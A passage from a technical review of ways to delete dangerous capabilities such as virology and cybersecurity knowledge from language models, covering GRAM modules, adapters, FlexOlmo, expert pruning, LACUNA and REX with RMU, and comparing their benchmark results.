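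The core score was already 0.88 with four modules, against 0.94 in the main experiment, which also had four. The two experiments differed in their data. Four topics out of 48 make up about 8% of the stories if all topics are equally common, but this experiment raised their share to 20%, which left less training for the core. The drop in performance on core text therefore seems to depend on how much text belongs to the special domains, not on how many domains there are. Cloud and colleagues had similarly found that the loss grew with the amount of text they routed.

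More modules also take up more storage. Each of these has about 1.6 million parameters, so twenty of them together are larger than the 26-million-parameter ordinary model. They don't slow the model down as long as at most one is on at a time.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Story topics are an easy case because the labels are clean and nobody needs a model that is expert in alien encounters. The 800-million-parameter model had more realistic domains. Its core data were 13.4 billion tokens of educational web text, 2.4 billion of program code and 160 million of general scientific papers. The four special domains had about 40 million tokens each:

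- virology papers from Europe PMC, a library of biomedical literature
- papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems
- nuclear physics papers, partly from the US Department of Energy
- code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code

Each module was a tenth as wide as the core's MLP block. Together the four added almost 200 million parameters, about a quarter of the ordinary model's size.

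On core text, the GRAM model scored about 1 whether or not a module was on, and the filtered models averaged 0.99. On virology, GRAM scored about 0.98 with the virology module on. On the forgotten domains, it scored about the same as the filtered models.

The core scored better here than on the stories, probably largely because of the experiment's design. The special domains made up only 1% of the text, so the core lost very little training when they were routed away from it. The core block was also as wide as the ordinary model's, whereas the story model's was narrower. Removing a larger part of the data, such as everything related to computer security, might weaken the core more.

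The close match on retained domains is weaker evidence than it looks. Roland and colleagues sampled virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics at three times their share of the data, and Lisp at four times, to bring GRAM's retained scores up to about the level of filtering. They suggest that GRAM also benefits from learning all four domains at once, while each filtered model learns at most one. That may be right, but this experiment can't separate the two effects. They did not report any such adjustment for the core and forgotten scores, so the agreement with filtering is more informative there.

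All these models only predict text. A commercial model is trained further to become an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that would strengthen or weaken the separation. The assistant might come to rely on a module during this training that is later deleted, for the same reason as when p_cr is 1.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the core text with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, in the proportion that makes the best use of a given amount of compute. The special domains stayed at 1% of the core data. At each size, they compared GRAM with one filtered model and kept only the core and virology.

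Core performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model at every size. The forgotten score fell as the models grew, as it did with filtering. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model spends most of its training on general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model has mastered those and gains more from facts found only in specialized text such as cybersecurity papers. The larger model would therefore fall further behind if it never saw those facts.

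This is encouraging for deletion, because the models that matter most are far larger than 5 billion parameters. But the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and ordinary models also improve as they grow. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in their shorter account that the bigger models are still better at the forgotten domains in absolute terms. A larger gap from an ordinary model therefore doesn't show that a model knows too little to help someone do harm.

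One exception is GRAM's virology score with the module on, which is well above the trend at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they ran the training. A large batch does not fit into memory, so the software works through it in pieces, adds up the gradients and then updates the parameters once. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces behind one update had to be of the same kind, such as all virology or all core text, because otherwise gradients from core text would have leaked into the virology module. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they found a way to freeze the right modules for each piece separately, so one update could draw on mixed text.

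Updates of a single kind had been holding down the retained scores, and this was why they had drawn on the special domains three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters the problem was gone, but they left the higher rates in place, and the virology module learned more than they intended. Their chart includes a dotted line to the value they would have expected. There was only one run at this size, so the line is a guess, though they did test the explanation on a smaller model. They trained GRAM and an ordinary model with 200 million parameters in both ways, without the extra virology, and measured all of them against the ordinary model with mixed updates:

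| Model | Updates | Core | Retained | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One kind of text | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | One kind of text | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GRAM | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

Mixed updates raised GRAM's retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the forgotten score almost unchanged, which fits the explanation. Roland and colleagues think the problem affects GRAM in particular, but the ordinary model also gained 0.24 on the same domains. About two thirds of GRAM's gain would therefore have occurred without any modules.

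The table also allows a fairer estimate of collateral loss. In the other runs below 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues compared a GRAM model trained on one kind of text at a time with an ordinary model trained on mixed updates, so some of GRAM's apparent loss came from the training procedure. When both models train the same way, GRAM is only 0.01 behind on core text, whether the updates are mixed or use one kind of text at a time. This result comes from a single run of each model.

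## Modules added to a base model that is already trained

A developer can also finish training the base model without the virology text, then add a module that is trained on that text. GRAM instead trains its core and modules together, so the core learns some virology.

### Why deletion is free by construction

If the module is a low-rank adapter, the developer trains a correction BA while keeping the weight matrix W frozen. Deleting the adapter therefore restores the base model, with the same output at every layer for any text.

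This needs no experiment to confirm, and it establishes two of the four premises. Without the adapter, the rest of the model works as well as it did before the adapter was added. It also has no more knowledge of virology than a filtered model, because a base trained without virology papers is a filtered model. GRAM has no such guarantee, because its core trains alongside the modules and can come to depend on them.

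Deleting an added module does not remove knowledge that the base model learned in pretraining. Qwen3.5, for example, could already answer most of WMDP's biology questions before Jin and colleagues changed it, and deleting an adapter would remove none of that knowledge. The developer therefore still has to label and filter the pretraining text, though only once.

In this argument, the excised model is also compared only with its own base. An ordinary model trained on everything may be better than that base, for two reasons. If the total compute is fixed, training the adapters leaves less compute for the base. The base also never learns from the special text, which can be useful elsewhere, as it was for GRAM's core on the children's stories.

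Another drawback is that a small adapter may not learn virology as well as the whole network would have, so users who are allowed to have the capability may get a weaker version of it.

### How much the adapters cost

Roland and colleagues measured these drawbacks with a method they call FT-LoRA. They trained a base model on core text only, froze it, and trained one adapter for each special domain. The adapters applied to the two weight matrices in each MLP block but not to the attention blocks. When training the adapters, they mixed core text with the special text, a technique known as rehearsal, so that an adapter would do less harm to general ability when it was on. The two stages together used as much compute as training one ordinary model.

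Each adapter had as many parameters as a GRAM module. In the 800-million-parameter model, this meant a rank of about 128, the width of the thin matrices A and B. A full MLP weight matrix in that model has 10.2 million entries, while A and B together have about 1 million. Because of the low rank, the correction can respond to only about 128 independent directions in the input, out of a possible 1,600.

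On the children's stories, they also fine-tuned a complete copy of the base for each topic, which avoids the limit on rank but means serving a separate model for every profile:

| Method | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Frozen base with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |

The adapters score only 0.84 on core text. Deletion didn't cause this loss, and a comparison with the base alone would not show it. Some of the loss may come from the adapters themselves, because the score is an average over five profiles, four of which have an adapter on.

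The adapters can't have removed more than filtering did, even though the score on the forgotten material is lower than the filtered model's. With every adapter off, this model is itself a filtered model that had less training, and it is worse at stories in general.

The copies scored 1.03 on retained topics and the adapters 0.93. Both had the same kind of two-stage training, so the adapters' limited capacity probably explains much of the difference.

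Roland and colleagues could shift the loss between the core and retained scores by changing the ratio of core to special text in the second stage. A higher ratio raised the core score from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered the retained score from 1.06 to 0.90, while the forgotten score stayed around 0.7. No ratio they tried raised the core score to the 0.96 achieved by filtering.

At 800 million parameters, the adapters did much better and roughly matched filtering on the core, retained and forgotten domains. They stayed close to filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The special domains made up only 1% of the text in these runs, compared with about 8% of the stories, so the adapters took very little training away from the base.

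Roland and colleagues caution that training only once on a small amount of specialised text favours low-rank adapters. A virology laboratory would presumably want a model trained on far more than 40 million tokens of virology, and an adapter might then compare less well.

Even with 1% special text, the adapters scored lower than GRAM in a single comparison at 200 million parameters, with mixed updates for both methods. The adapters scored 0.94 on core text and 0.90 on retained domains, while GRAM scored 0.99 and 1.11. The adapters' forgotten score was also lower, at 0.61 against 0.69, as expected when no special text ever reaches the base.

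### Small MLP or adapter

GRAM and FT-LoRA differ in both their training procedure and the form of their modules. To separate the two effects, Roland and colleagues trained all four combinations on a 100-million-parameter model. Adapters and small MLP blocks worked about equally well when trained with GRAM, and also when trained on top of a frozen base. The training procedure made more difference than the form of the module.

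All the modules in this test had the same number of parameters, so the test doesn't show that size is unimportant. But a developer who wants GRAM's results can't get them by using MLP blocks instead of adapters on a frozen base.

### Several modules at once

Four modules give sixteen capability profiles only if every combination of them works. A laboratory that studies both viruses and the security of its own equipment, for example, would need two modules on at once.

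With two adapters on, a layer computes with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but each adapter was trained to correct W without the other present. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four adapters in the 800-million-parameter model, its virology score was worse than with the virology adapter alone, and so were its scores in the other categories. GRAM's virology score stayed high whether one module was on or all four.

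If adapters can't be combined, the developer has to train a separate one for each combination of domains, which means fifteen adapters for four domains. Turning off three of the four adapters can also improve the model, so a deletion test that compares the result with the full model would show a gain only because the full model was poor.

Roland and colleagues say they have no clear account of this difference between GRAM and FT-LoRA. One possible cause is double correction. If the virology and nuclear physics adapters both shift the model towards the style of scientific papers, having both on would shift it too far. But GRAM's modules also add up, and GRAM never has more than one on during training, so double correction should affect it too. GRAM's core may be less disrupted by the modules because it keeps learning while they switch on and off, whereas a frozen base cannot adjust. The form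 of the module could also play a part, since this comparison covered only GRAM's MLP modules and FT-LoRA's adapters.

### FlexOlmo: experts from separate data owners

*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses full-size experts as modules, and a router chooses among them. It was designed for organisations, such as hospitals or publishers, that have valuable text but won't share it. An organisation trains an expert on its own computers, contributes only the weights, and can withdraw the expert later. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, leads the project.

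Shi and colleagues start from a public model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner sets up a small mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's MLP blocks. The owner freezes one copy, along with the attention blocks, and trains the other on 50 billion tokens of private data. Because all the owners train against the same frozen model, their experts should work together in one network even though they were trained separately.

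Leaving out this joint training with the frozen expert cut a four-expert version's maths score to 19.3, compared with about 45 or more for the versions that included it.

The router is normally a problem for such a design, because it needs data from all the experts to learn to choose between them. Shi and colleagues give each expert *i* its own vector rᵢ. This vector starts as the average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of the owner's documents, and the owner then trains it together with the expert. Shi and colleagues stack these vectors to merge the experts. For each token x, the model computes a score rᵢ · x for every expert, runs the four with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Each added expert also gets a small negative bias, so it handles only text that clearly suits it.

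The full version has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. Shi and colleagues simulated the owners with data they had themselves. They also trained ordinary copies of the public model on each dataset, with nothing frozen:

| Model | News writing | Maths | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 76.0 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 55.9 |
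| Copy trained on news | 77.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 36.4 |
| Copy trained on maths | 42.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
| Copy trained on code | 45.1 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| FlexOlmo, all experts | 80.7 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 60.4 |

The copies improved in their own subjects but got much worse in others. The code copy's MMLU score fell almost to chance. FlexOlmo kept most of the gains and avoided these losses.

The merged model's main drawback is its size. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them on each token, while the public model has 7 billion. The four-expert version scored 47.8 on average. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice the compute, but only 46.3 with the same compute as the four-expert version and half the data. Keeping the data separate therefore seems to do little harm to performance for a given amount of compute.

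Ai2 describes a variant called FlexMoRE whose low-rank experts, in the best configuration, outperform full-size ones with less than a third of the parameters. Tasks that depend on reasoning needed a higher rank than tasks that depend on facts, so an adapter for recalling facts about viruses could be smaller than one for working out an attack on a computer system.

### Opting out of the news data

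Deleting all seven added experts restores the public model exactly, for the same reason as with adapters. That reason doesn't apply when one owner opts out, because this deletes only one expert and nobody has trained the remaining six as a combination. Finding out how well they work requires a test.

Ai2 (2025) promoted FlexOlmo by claiming that an owner could opt out "without any major damage". Shi and colleagues tested this by removing the news expert. The score on news writing fell from 80.7, while scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Those tasks were nine multiple-choice benchmarks, code and maths, according to The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*.

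Deleting an expert also removes its vector, so the router can no longer choose it. If the news expert is deleted, a news token that used to run through it and three others now runs through those three and the expert with the fifth-highest score. As an invented example, suppose the scores are 3 for news, 2 for the public expert, 1 each for educational text and creative writing, and 0 for academic papers. If the weights of the chosen four add up to one, the deletion raises the public expert's share from 22% to 53% and the academic expert's from 0% to 7%. The token still runs through four experts, though the newly chosen one may have little to do with news. In GRAM, by contrast, nothing takes the place of a deleted module.

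News is an easy subject for this test, because the public model already scored 76.0 without the news data, less than 5 points below the full FlexOlmo. The task was to continue a news article from its first 32 tokens. A model could do well without knowing any news, because another language model graded the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency.

Deleting the maths or code expert would be a harder test. In maths, the full model scores 40 points higher than the public one. In code, the copy trained only on maths scored 15.8, not far below the full model's 17.2. If the maths expert learned as much about programming as that copy did, the model could keep most of its ability to write code after the code expert is deleted.

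Deleting the expert would still have removed the code owner's data from the model. Shi and colleagues state that deleting an expert from FlexOlmo guarantees this, and the design largely supports their claim, since no other expert has trained on that owner's text. The version with the best average score is a small exception. Its router had extra training on public documents that a classifier had picked for their resemblance to each owner's data, and this training adjusted all the experts' vectors together. The six vectors that remain after a deletion may therefore differ slightly from what they would have been without the seventh owner.

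Deleting an expert module is probably enough for a publisher whose licence has expired. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability needs to do more than delete one expert, because another may have learned the same skill from data that was not withdrawn.

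## Experts and weights that specialise without being told to

GRAM's modules and FlexOlmo's experts hold separate subjects because somebody sorted the training text first. Most mixture-of-experts models learn from unsorted text, but their routers may still learn to send virology to some experts and poetry to others. If so, a developer could delete the virology experts from a finished model without retraining it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who want to make models smaller by removing experts that a particular use, such as coding, doesn't need.

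### How researchers score experts

To find a subject's experts, researchers run sample text through the model and record what the router does. For each token, the router gives a weight g to every expert it picks and zero to the rest. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, start from two simple scores:

frequency = number of tokens with g > 0

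gating score = sum of g over all tokens

Suppose the router picks one expert for 1,000 tokens with a weight of 0.05 each time, and another for 200 tokens with a weight of 0.5 each time. The first expert has the higher frequency, but the second has the higher gating score because its weights sum to 100 rather than 50.

Both scores ignore what the expert actually outputs. An expert can have a large weight and still change the token's vector very little. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a third score, which adds up a product over all tokens:

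expert score = Σ g × ‖output‖ × (1 − similarity)

Here ‖output‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. The similarity is between the token's vector before and after the experts process it, so tokens that the experts hardly change contribute little.

In DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, the 16 experts with the highest gating scores in each layer were largely different for maths, science and coding. The top 128 overlapped more, especially in the early layers. Five coding problems were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128 for coding.

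### Deleting a subject's own experts

Dong and colleagues then deleted the experts that were in a layer's top 128 for one subject but not for either of the other two. They do not report how many experts this removed. It can't be more than 128 of the 256 in any layer, and is presumably well below that because the subjects' lists overlap. AIME24 is a maths competition, GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions and LiveCodeBench a set of programming problems:

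| Experts deleted | AIME24 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Maths only | 67.33 (−9.75) | 69.19 (−1.72) | 65.27 (+1.95) |
| Coding only | 78.67 (+1.59) | 71.72 (+0.81) | 55.68 (−7.64) |
| Science only | 79.33 (+2.25) | 59.09 (−11.82) | 61.07 (−2.25) |

Each deletion caused the largest loss in the subject it targeted, and no other subject lost more than 2.25 points, even though nobody designed the model so that subjects could be removed separately.

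But the model also kept most of the targeted ability. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Deleting the science experts removed 11.82 of the model's 45.91 points above chance, or about 26%. Jin and colleagues removed about 87% of Qwen3.5's above-chance accuracy on biosecurity by deleting experts they had trained for the purpose. Without its maths experts, DeepSeek-R1 still solves two thirds of the AIME24 problems. These results support the second premise of the argument for deletion well, but they clearly contradict the third, that the rest of the model cannot do the task.

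Some of the numbers are also less reliable than they look. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the maths loss is about three problems, and the gains of one or two points are probably noise. Dong and colleagues picked the science experts using GPQA's main set, which includes their test questions, and this overlap may have enlarged the science loss.

The result also depends on the score used to choose the experts. When the researchers used their own score instead of the gating score, deleting the science experts reduced performance on GPQA by 12.68 points, but deleting the coding experts reduced performance on LiveCodeBench by only 1.05 points. They suspect that fewer experts met the selection rule under their score because it ranks more of the same experts highly in every subject.

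### A few experts that every subject needs

Dong and colleagues also kept the top 128 experts for a subject and deleted the other half. They ranked the experts either by how often the model used them or by gating score, and the two selections were about 90% the same. Yet the model solved 19% of the AIME24 problems with the experts chosen by frequency and 70% with those chosen by gating score, so a small number of experts probably made most of the difference.

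Su, Li and colleagues (2025) identified experts of this kind in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. Deleting just three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while deleting three random experts raised it only to 8.71. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 8.70 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.7 equally likely tokens.

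On rare occasions, these super experts output values far larger than any others in the network. Later layers carry these values forward, and the attention blocks use them to form attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse and the attention blocks no longer distribute attention properly.

The damage varied by task. Qwen3's score fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on GSM8K's maths word problems, but only from 79.5% to 76.1% on easy science questions. Su and colleagues found the same super experts on web text, encyclopedia text, maths and code, and further training of the model did not change which experts they were, so the larger drop in maths isn't enough to show that the three experts specialise in it.

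A frequency count could easily rank a super expert low, because its extreme outputs are rare. Anyone who deletes experts by score should therefore first check that none of them is a super expert. Comparing the deletion with a random one does not replace this check, because a random draw will almost never include a super expert.

DeepSeek-R1 has ten super experts. When Su and colleagues deleted them, the model's AIME24 score fell from 79.3% to zero and its GPQA score from 71.5% to 5.1%. Guessing would have scored about 25% on GPQA, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, which alone would have given little indication of how badly the model was damaged.

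### Coding without the coding experts

Jha deleted half of Qwen3.6's experts, keeping those that contributed most on a sample consisting mainly of code. Perplexity rose by 2.1% on code, from 5.38 to 5.49, and by 131% on general chat, from 5.20 to 12.00. The experts clearly differ by domain, but this pruning preserved one domain at the expense of another, whereas a developer worried about virology needs to remove one domain and keep everything else.

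Jha also ranked the experts by the ratio of their contribution on code to their contribution on general text, and kept the half with the highest ratios. The resulting model solved only 20% of the 164 programming problems, compared with 90% for the model that kept the largest contributors. Ranking by ratio discards experts that contribute heavily to every kind of text, and these do shared work such as syntax and formatting.

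This helps explain why DeepSeek-R1 kept so much of its ability in each subject after losing its specialist experts. If much of a capability depends on experts that every subject uses, deleting the specialists leaves much of it intact, while deleting the shared experts damages every subject.

How often a model uses an expert for a task is also weak evidence that the task needs it. Jha made a smaller version of Qwen3.6 with only a quarter of its experts. When the original model processed its own solutions to the 164 test problems, it gave 49% to 60% of its routing weight to experts that the smaller version lacks. The smaller version still solved 79% of the problems. The deleted experts' share of the routing weight was only one percentage point higher on the problems it failed than on those it solved, a difference that could be due to chance.

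Jha's model with a random half of its experts predicted code better than the original but wrote much worse programs. A similar mismatch appeared when the experts were chosen carefully. The version with a quarter of its experts predicted code better than the one with three eighths (5.45 against 5.89, where lower is better) but solved fewer problems (79% against 86%).

Other models may have less specialised experts than DeepSeek-R1. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted more and more experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Scores in all subject groups were best with about three quarters of the experts left, matched the original with about half left, and fell as more were deleted. If each subject had its own experts, scores in some subjects should have fallen much earlier than in others.

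Salim and colleagues caution that they chose the experts using general text, which favours generalists, so text from a single subject might have given a different result. They also say that experts overlap partly because developers usually add a term to the training loss that spreads tokens evenly across the experts, so that no hardware sits idle. This pushes the router to send some tokens to experts that don't suit them particularly well.

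### Neurons inside the experts

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and they need not all serve the same subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the layer's output:

importance = √Σ(p × a)² × ‖w‖

Here p is the router's weight for the expert, a is the neuron's activation, and w is the vector the neuron writes when active. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample.

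In six models, researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for domains such as medicine, maths and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%. So the neurons specialise, although different domains share more neurons than chance would predict.

Neurons used by only one domain were concentrated in certain experts. Depending on the model, about 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons. Deleting those experts would also remove neurons that other domains use, and would leave about 17% to 34% of the neurons that only the target domain uses.

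Zhou and colleagues deleted a domain's top neurons and report that models rely on them. They also deleted half of Qwen3's neurons. When they chose which neurons to keep to suit eleven domains, the model scored 0.6% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 4% on MBPP, a similar set. When they chose using only the five domains in which the model writes its own answers, it scored 63% and 67%. This second version also kept 80% of Qwen3's original performance on multiple-choice tasks, although those tasks weren't used to choose the neurons. The choice of neurons can therefore determine whether an ability works at all, but leaving a type of task out of the sample doesn't reliably remove the ability to do it.

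Which neurons rank highest also depends on the format of the task. Within one subject, multiple-choice text and free-form text shared only about 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. The neurons a developer finds with WMDP's multiple-choice questions may therefore partly handle the multiple-choice format. Deleting them could lower the WMDP score but leave the model's ability to write about virology largely intact.

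### A coding region of single weights

Researchers can go further and look at individual weights. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, scored every weight by multiplying its value by its gradient and taking the absolute size. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They took the top 0.5% of weights for code, removed any that were also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia text, and set the rest to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of other weights of similar size in the same matrices. None of these three models is a mixture of experts:

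| Model | Weights deleted | HumanEval | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.29 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.25 |
| | Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 38.4 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 6.26 |
| | Coding region | 0.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 | 7.84 |
| | Control | 32.3 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 48.8 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.28 |
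| | Coding region | 0.0 | 55.5 | 67.4 | 21.47 |
| | Control | 47.0 | 63.5 | 66.6 | 14.94 |

All three models lost the ability to solve HumanEval problems, and the control shows that the number and size of the deleted weights can't explain the loss. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell by 1.6 to 10.2 points.

Maths suffered much more, with the larger Llama losing 63.5 of its 81.5 points on GSM8K. Kum and colleagues therefore call the region biased towards code rather than exclusive to it. They consider general language ability intact because perplexity less than doubled, but this seems generous for the larger Llama. Its perplexity rose from 8.29 to 15.25, which means that it gave the correct next token, on average, little more than half the probability it had before.

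A model that scores zero on HumanEval may still have some knowledge of programming. It has to write complete programs that pass every test, so losing one skill that all programs need would be enough to produce that score. Kum and colleagues found the region using ten programming languages, but not Python, the language HumanEval uses. The region therefore probably holds something common to many languages, and the model may need it to write working programs even though much of its programming knowledge is stored elsewhere.

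### When deletion gives the wrong impression

Parts of a network can compensate for the loss of others. If a deleted part normally supplied a fact, a later layer may supply it instead. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

If two neurons each hold the same fact about a virus, and either one is enough for a right answer, the model will still answer correctly after either is deleted alone. A researcher who tests neurons one at a time would conclude that neither holds the fact, although deleting both would remove it. The router in a mixture of experts can have a similar effect, because it replaces a deleted expert with the next-ranked one.

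A small drop in performance after a module is deleted may therefore be weak evidence of what the module contained. The test is still a valid measure of the model after deletion, since a user would get the same help from the remaining parts. But testing parts one at a time is a poor way to decide what to delete, so developers need to try deletions in combination.

Kum and colleagues' data may contain an example. They compressed or lightly retrained their models in 21 ways and then looked for the coding region again. The new region typically contained about 60% of the old one. Deleting the whole old region still brought the HumanEval score to zero or close to it in all 21 cases, but deleting only the weights common to both regions brought it all the way to zero in just four. The remaining weights may have compensated, or the smaller deletion may have done less damage.

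Deletion can also improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) deleted attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, one at a time. They took the ten heads whose deletion helped a task most, tried deleting every combination of up to three, and tested the best combination on new problems. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, went from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. Scores improved for all twelve pairs of model and task that they report, though most rose by less than 3 points.

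They offer a possible explanation, which they prove only for a simplified attention model. Suppose two equally common tasks share an input U, which is either 1 or −1. The right answer to task A ignores U, and the right answer to task B includes a × U. A model that must use the same coefficient c for both has this average squared error from U:

error = ½c² + ½(a − c)²

The overall error is smallest at c = a/2, which is wrong for both tasks. Nguyen and colleagues show that ordinary training can put this coefficient into one head. Deleting that head sets c to zero. Although training had found the best overall solution, the error on task A then falls from a²/4 to zero, while the error on task B rises from a²/4 to a².

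In a deletion study, a gain on one retained task may therefore come with a loss on another that nobody tested.

### Looking for knowledge in a known place

Usually nobody knows where a model stores a fact, so researchers can't independently check a method for finding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models where this location is known. They continued the training of two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a random 5% of the weights that could store such facts, with no overlap. They applied gradient routing to individual weights, so that text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.

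Boglioni and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to remove three of the groups and keep three, then checked which weights each method changed. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those that store the forget groups' facts gets a higher score for change than a randomly chosen weight from the rest. A method that changes weights without regard to where the facts are stored would get 0.5, and one that targets them perfectly would get 1.

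On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO did best of the three methods but scored only 0.515. Judging by its answers, the model still forgot the addresses almost as well with SimNPO as with a method that was given their location. That second method used a very simple unlearning rule, scored 0.915, and leaked the fewest addresses when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other invented people. So a model can stop giving an answer even when the unlearning method has mostly missed the weights that store it.

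The test is harder than real cases for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, because these methods pick out whole components of the network and LACUNA scatters each group's facts at random across nearly all of them. Knowledge that a model has organised by itself may be more concentrated, as Zhou and colleagues' neurons are. But AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better when Boglioni and colleagues looked only inside the components that the methods had picked. The test also differs from removing a capability such as virology, which consists of many facts and skills, because an email address is a single fact.

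Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters or modules during training instead of searching for it later. For an already trained model, Jin and colleagues avoid some of this search by training the knowledge into new experts and then deleting those experts.

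## Moving existing knowledge into new experts and deleting them

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method from Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the main attempt so far to make a finished model separable. The developer starts with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, in which virology is mixed with everything else. GRAM requires training a new model from scratch, while REX needs only 210 to 270 million tokens of extra training for biosecurity and about 10 million for cybersecurity.

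They tested it on three open models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 have 40 layers with 256 experts each, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 each. In all three, the router picks eight experts per token, and every token also goes through an MLP block regardless of routing.

### Copying experts and steering text towards the copies

REX begins by finding experts that biosecurity text uses more than other text does. Jin and colleagues run both kinds of text through the model, count how often the router picks each expert, and subtract:

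difference = frequency on biosecurity text − frequency on general text

In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference. Counting only how often each expert is used on biosecurity text would tend to select experts that are used often on any subject. Each copy also gets the vector that the router uses to score the original, so at first the router sends it the same tokens.

They then scale down the eight originals, to half strength for Qwen3.5 with biosecurity. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for the same tokens, and training would take much longer. Setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

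Jin and colleagues then train the model on a mixture of biosecurity text and educational web pages, updating only the experts and the routers. On biosecurity text, the copies are the only experts that learn. On web pages, only the originals run and learn, because the software sets the copies' router scores to minus infinity before the router chooses experts. The originals therefore have to handle ordinary text without the copies. The researchers also expect the originals to forget biosecurity gradually, since they no longer learn from text about it.

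In four of the six combinations of model and domain, including Qwen3.5 with biosecurity, the copies had a learning rate of zero, so they hold only the knowledge the originals had before the training. In these cases, moving the knowledge amounts to keeping it in the copies, training the router to favor them, and letting the originals lose it.

Two extra terms in the training loss steer the router. The mass loss depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the copies. With the values for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, it is:

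on biosecurity text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

on general text: 1 × max(0, z − 0.02)

The loss is zero once the copies get at least 75% of the weight on biosecurity text and at most 2% on general text. However, a copy with very little weight can still take one of the eight places, so the rank loss also keeps copies out of the top eight on general text:

30 × max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here h is the highest score of any copy, and s is the eighth-highest score among the originals, which a copy would have to beat. The loss is zero once every copy scores at least 0.1 below s. The router has to learn to score the copies this low because the software hides them only during training, and the router scores every expert when someone uses the model.

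On biosecurity text, the copies' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, with far less training, their share reached only 35–47%. The limit on general text did not hold everywhere. In Intern-S2 with biosecurity, the copies still had about 20% of the weight, ten times the intended maximum.

### Cleaning up with RMU

Deleting the copies leaves much of the knowledge behind. Some is in the original experts, which have not forgotten it completely, and some is in the attention and always-on blocks, which the training did not change. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the remaining model with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), an unlearning method from a later version of the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues had first pushed the model's activations from those of an expert towards those of a novice. RMU uses a random direction instead:

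loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(general) − h_before(general)‖²

Here h is a token's vector at one early layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push h. The second term penalises changes on general text, and α sets its weight.

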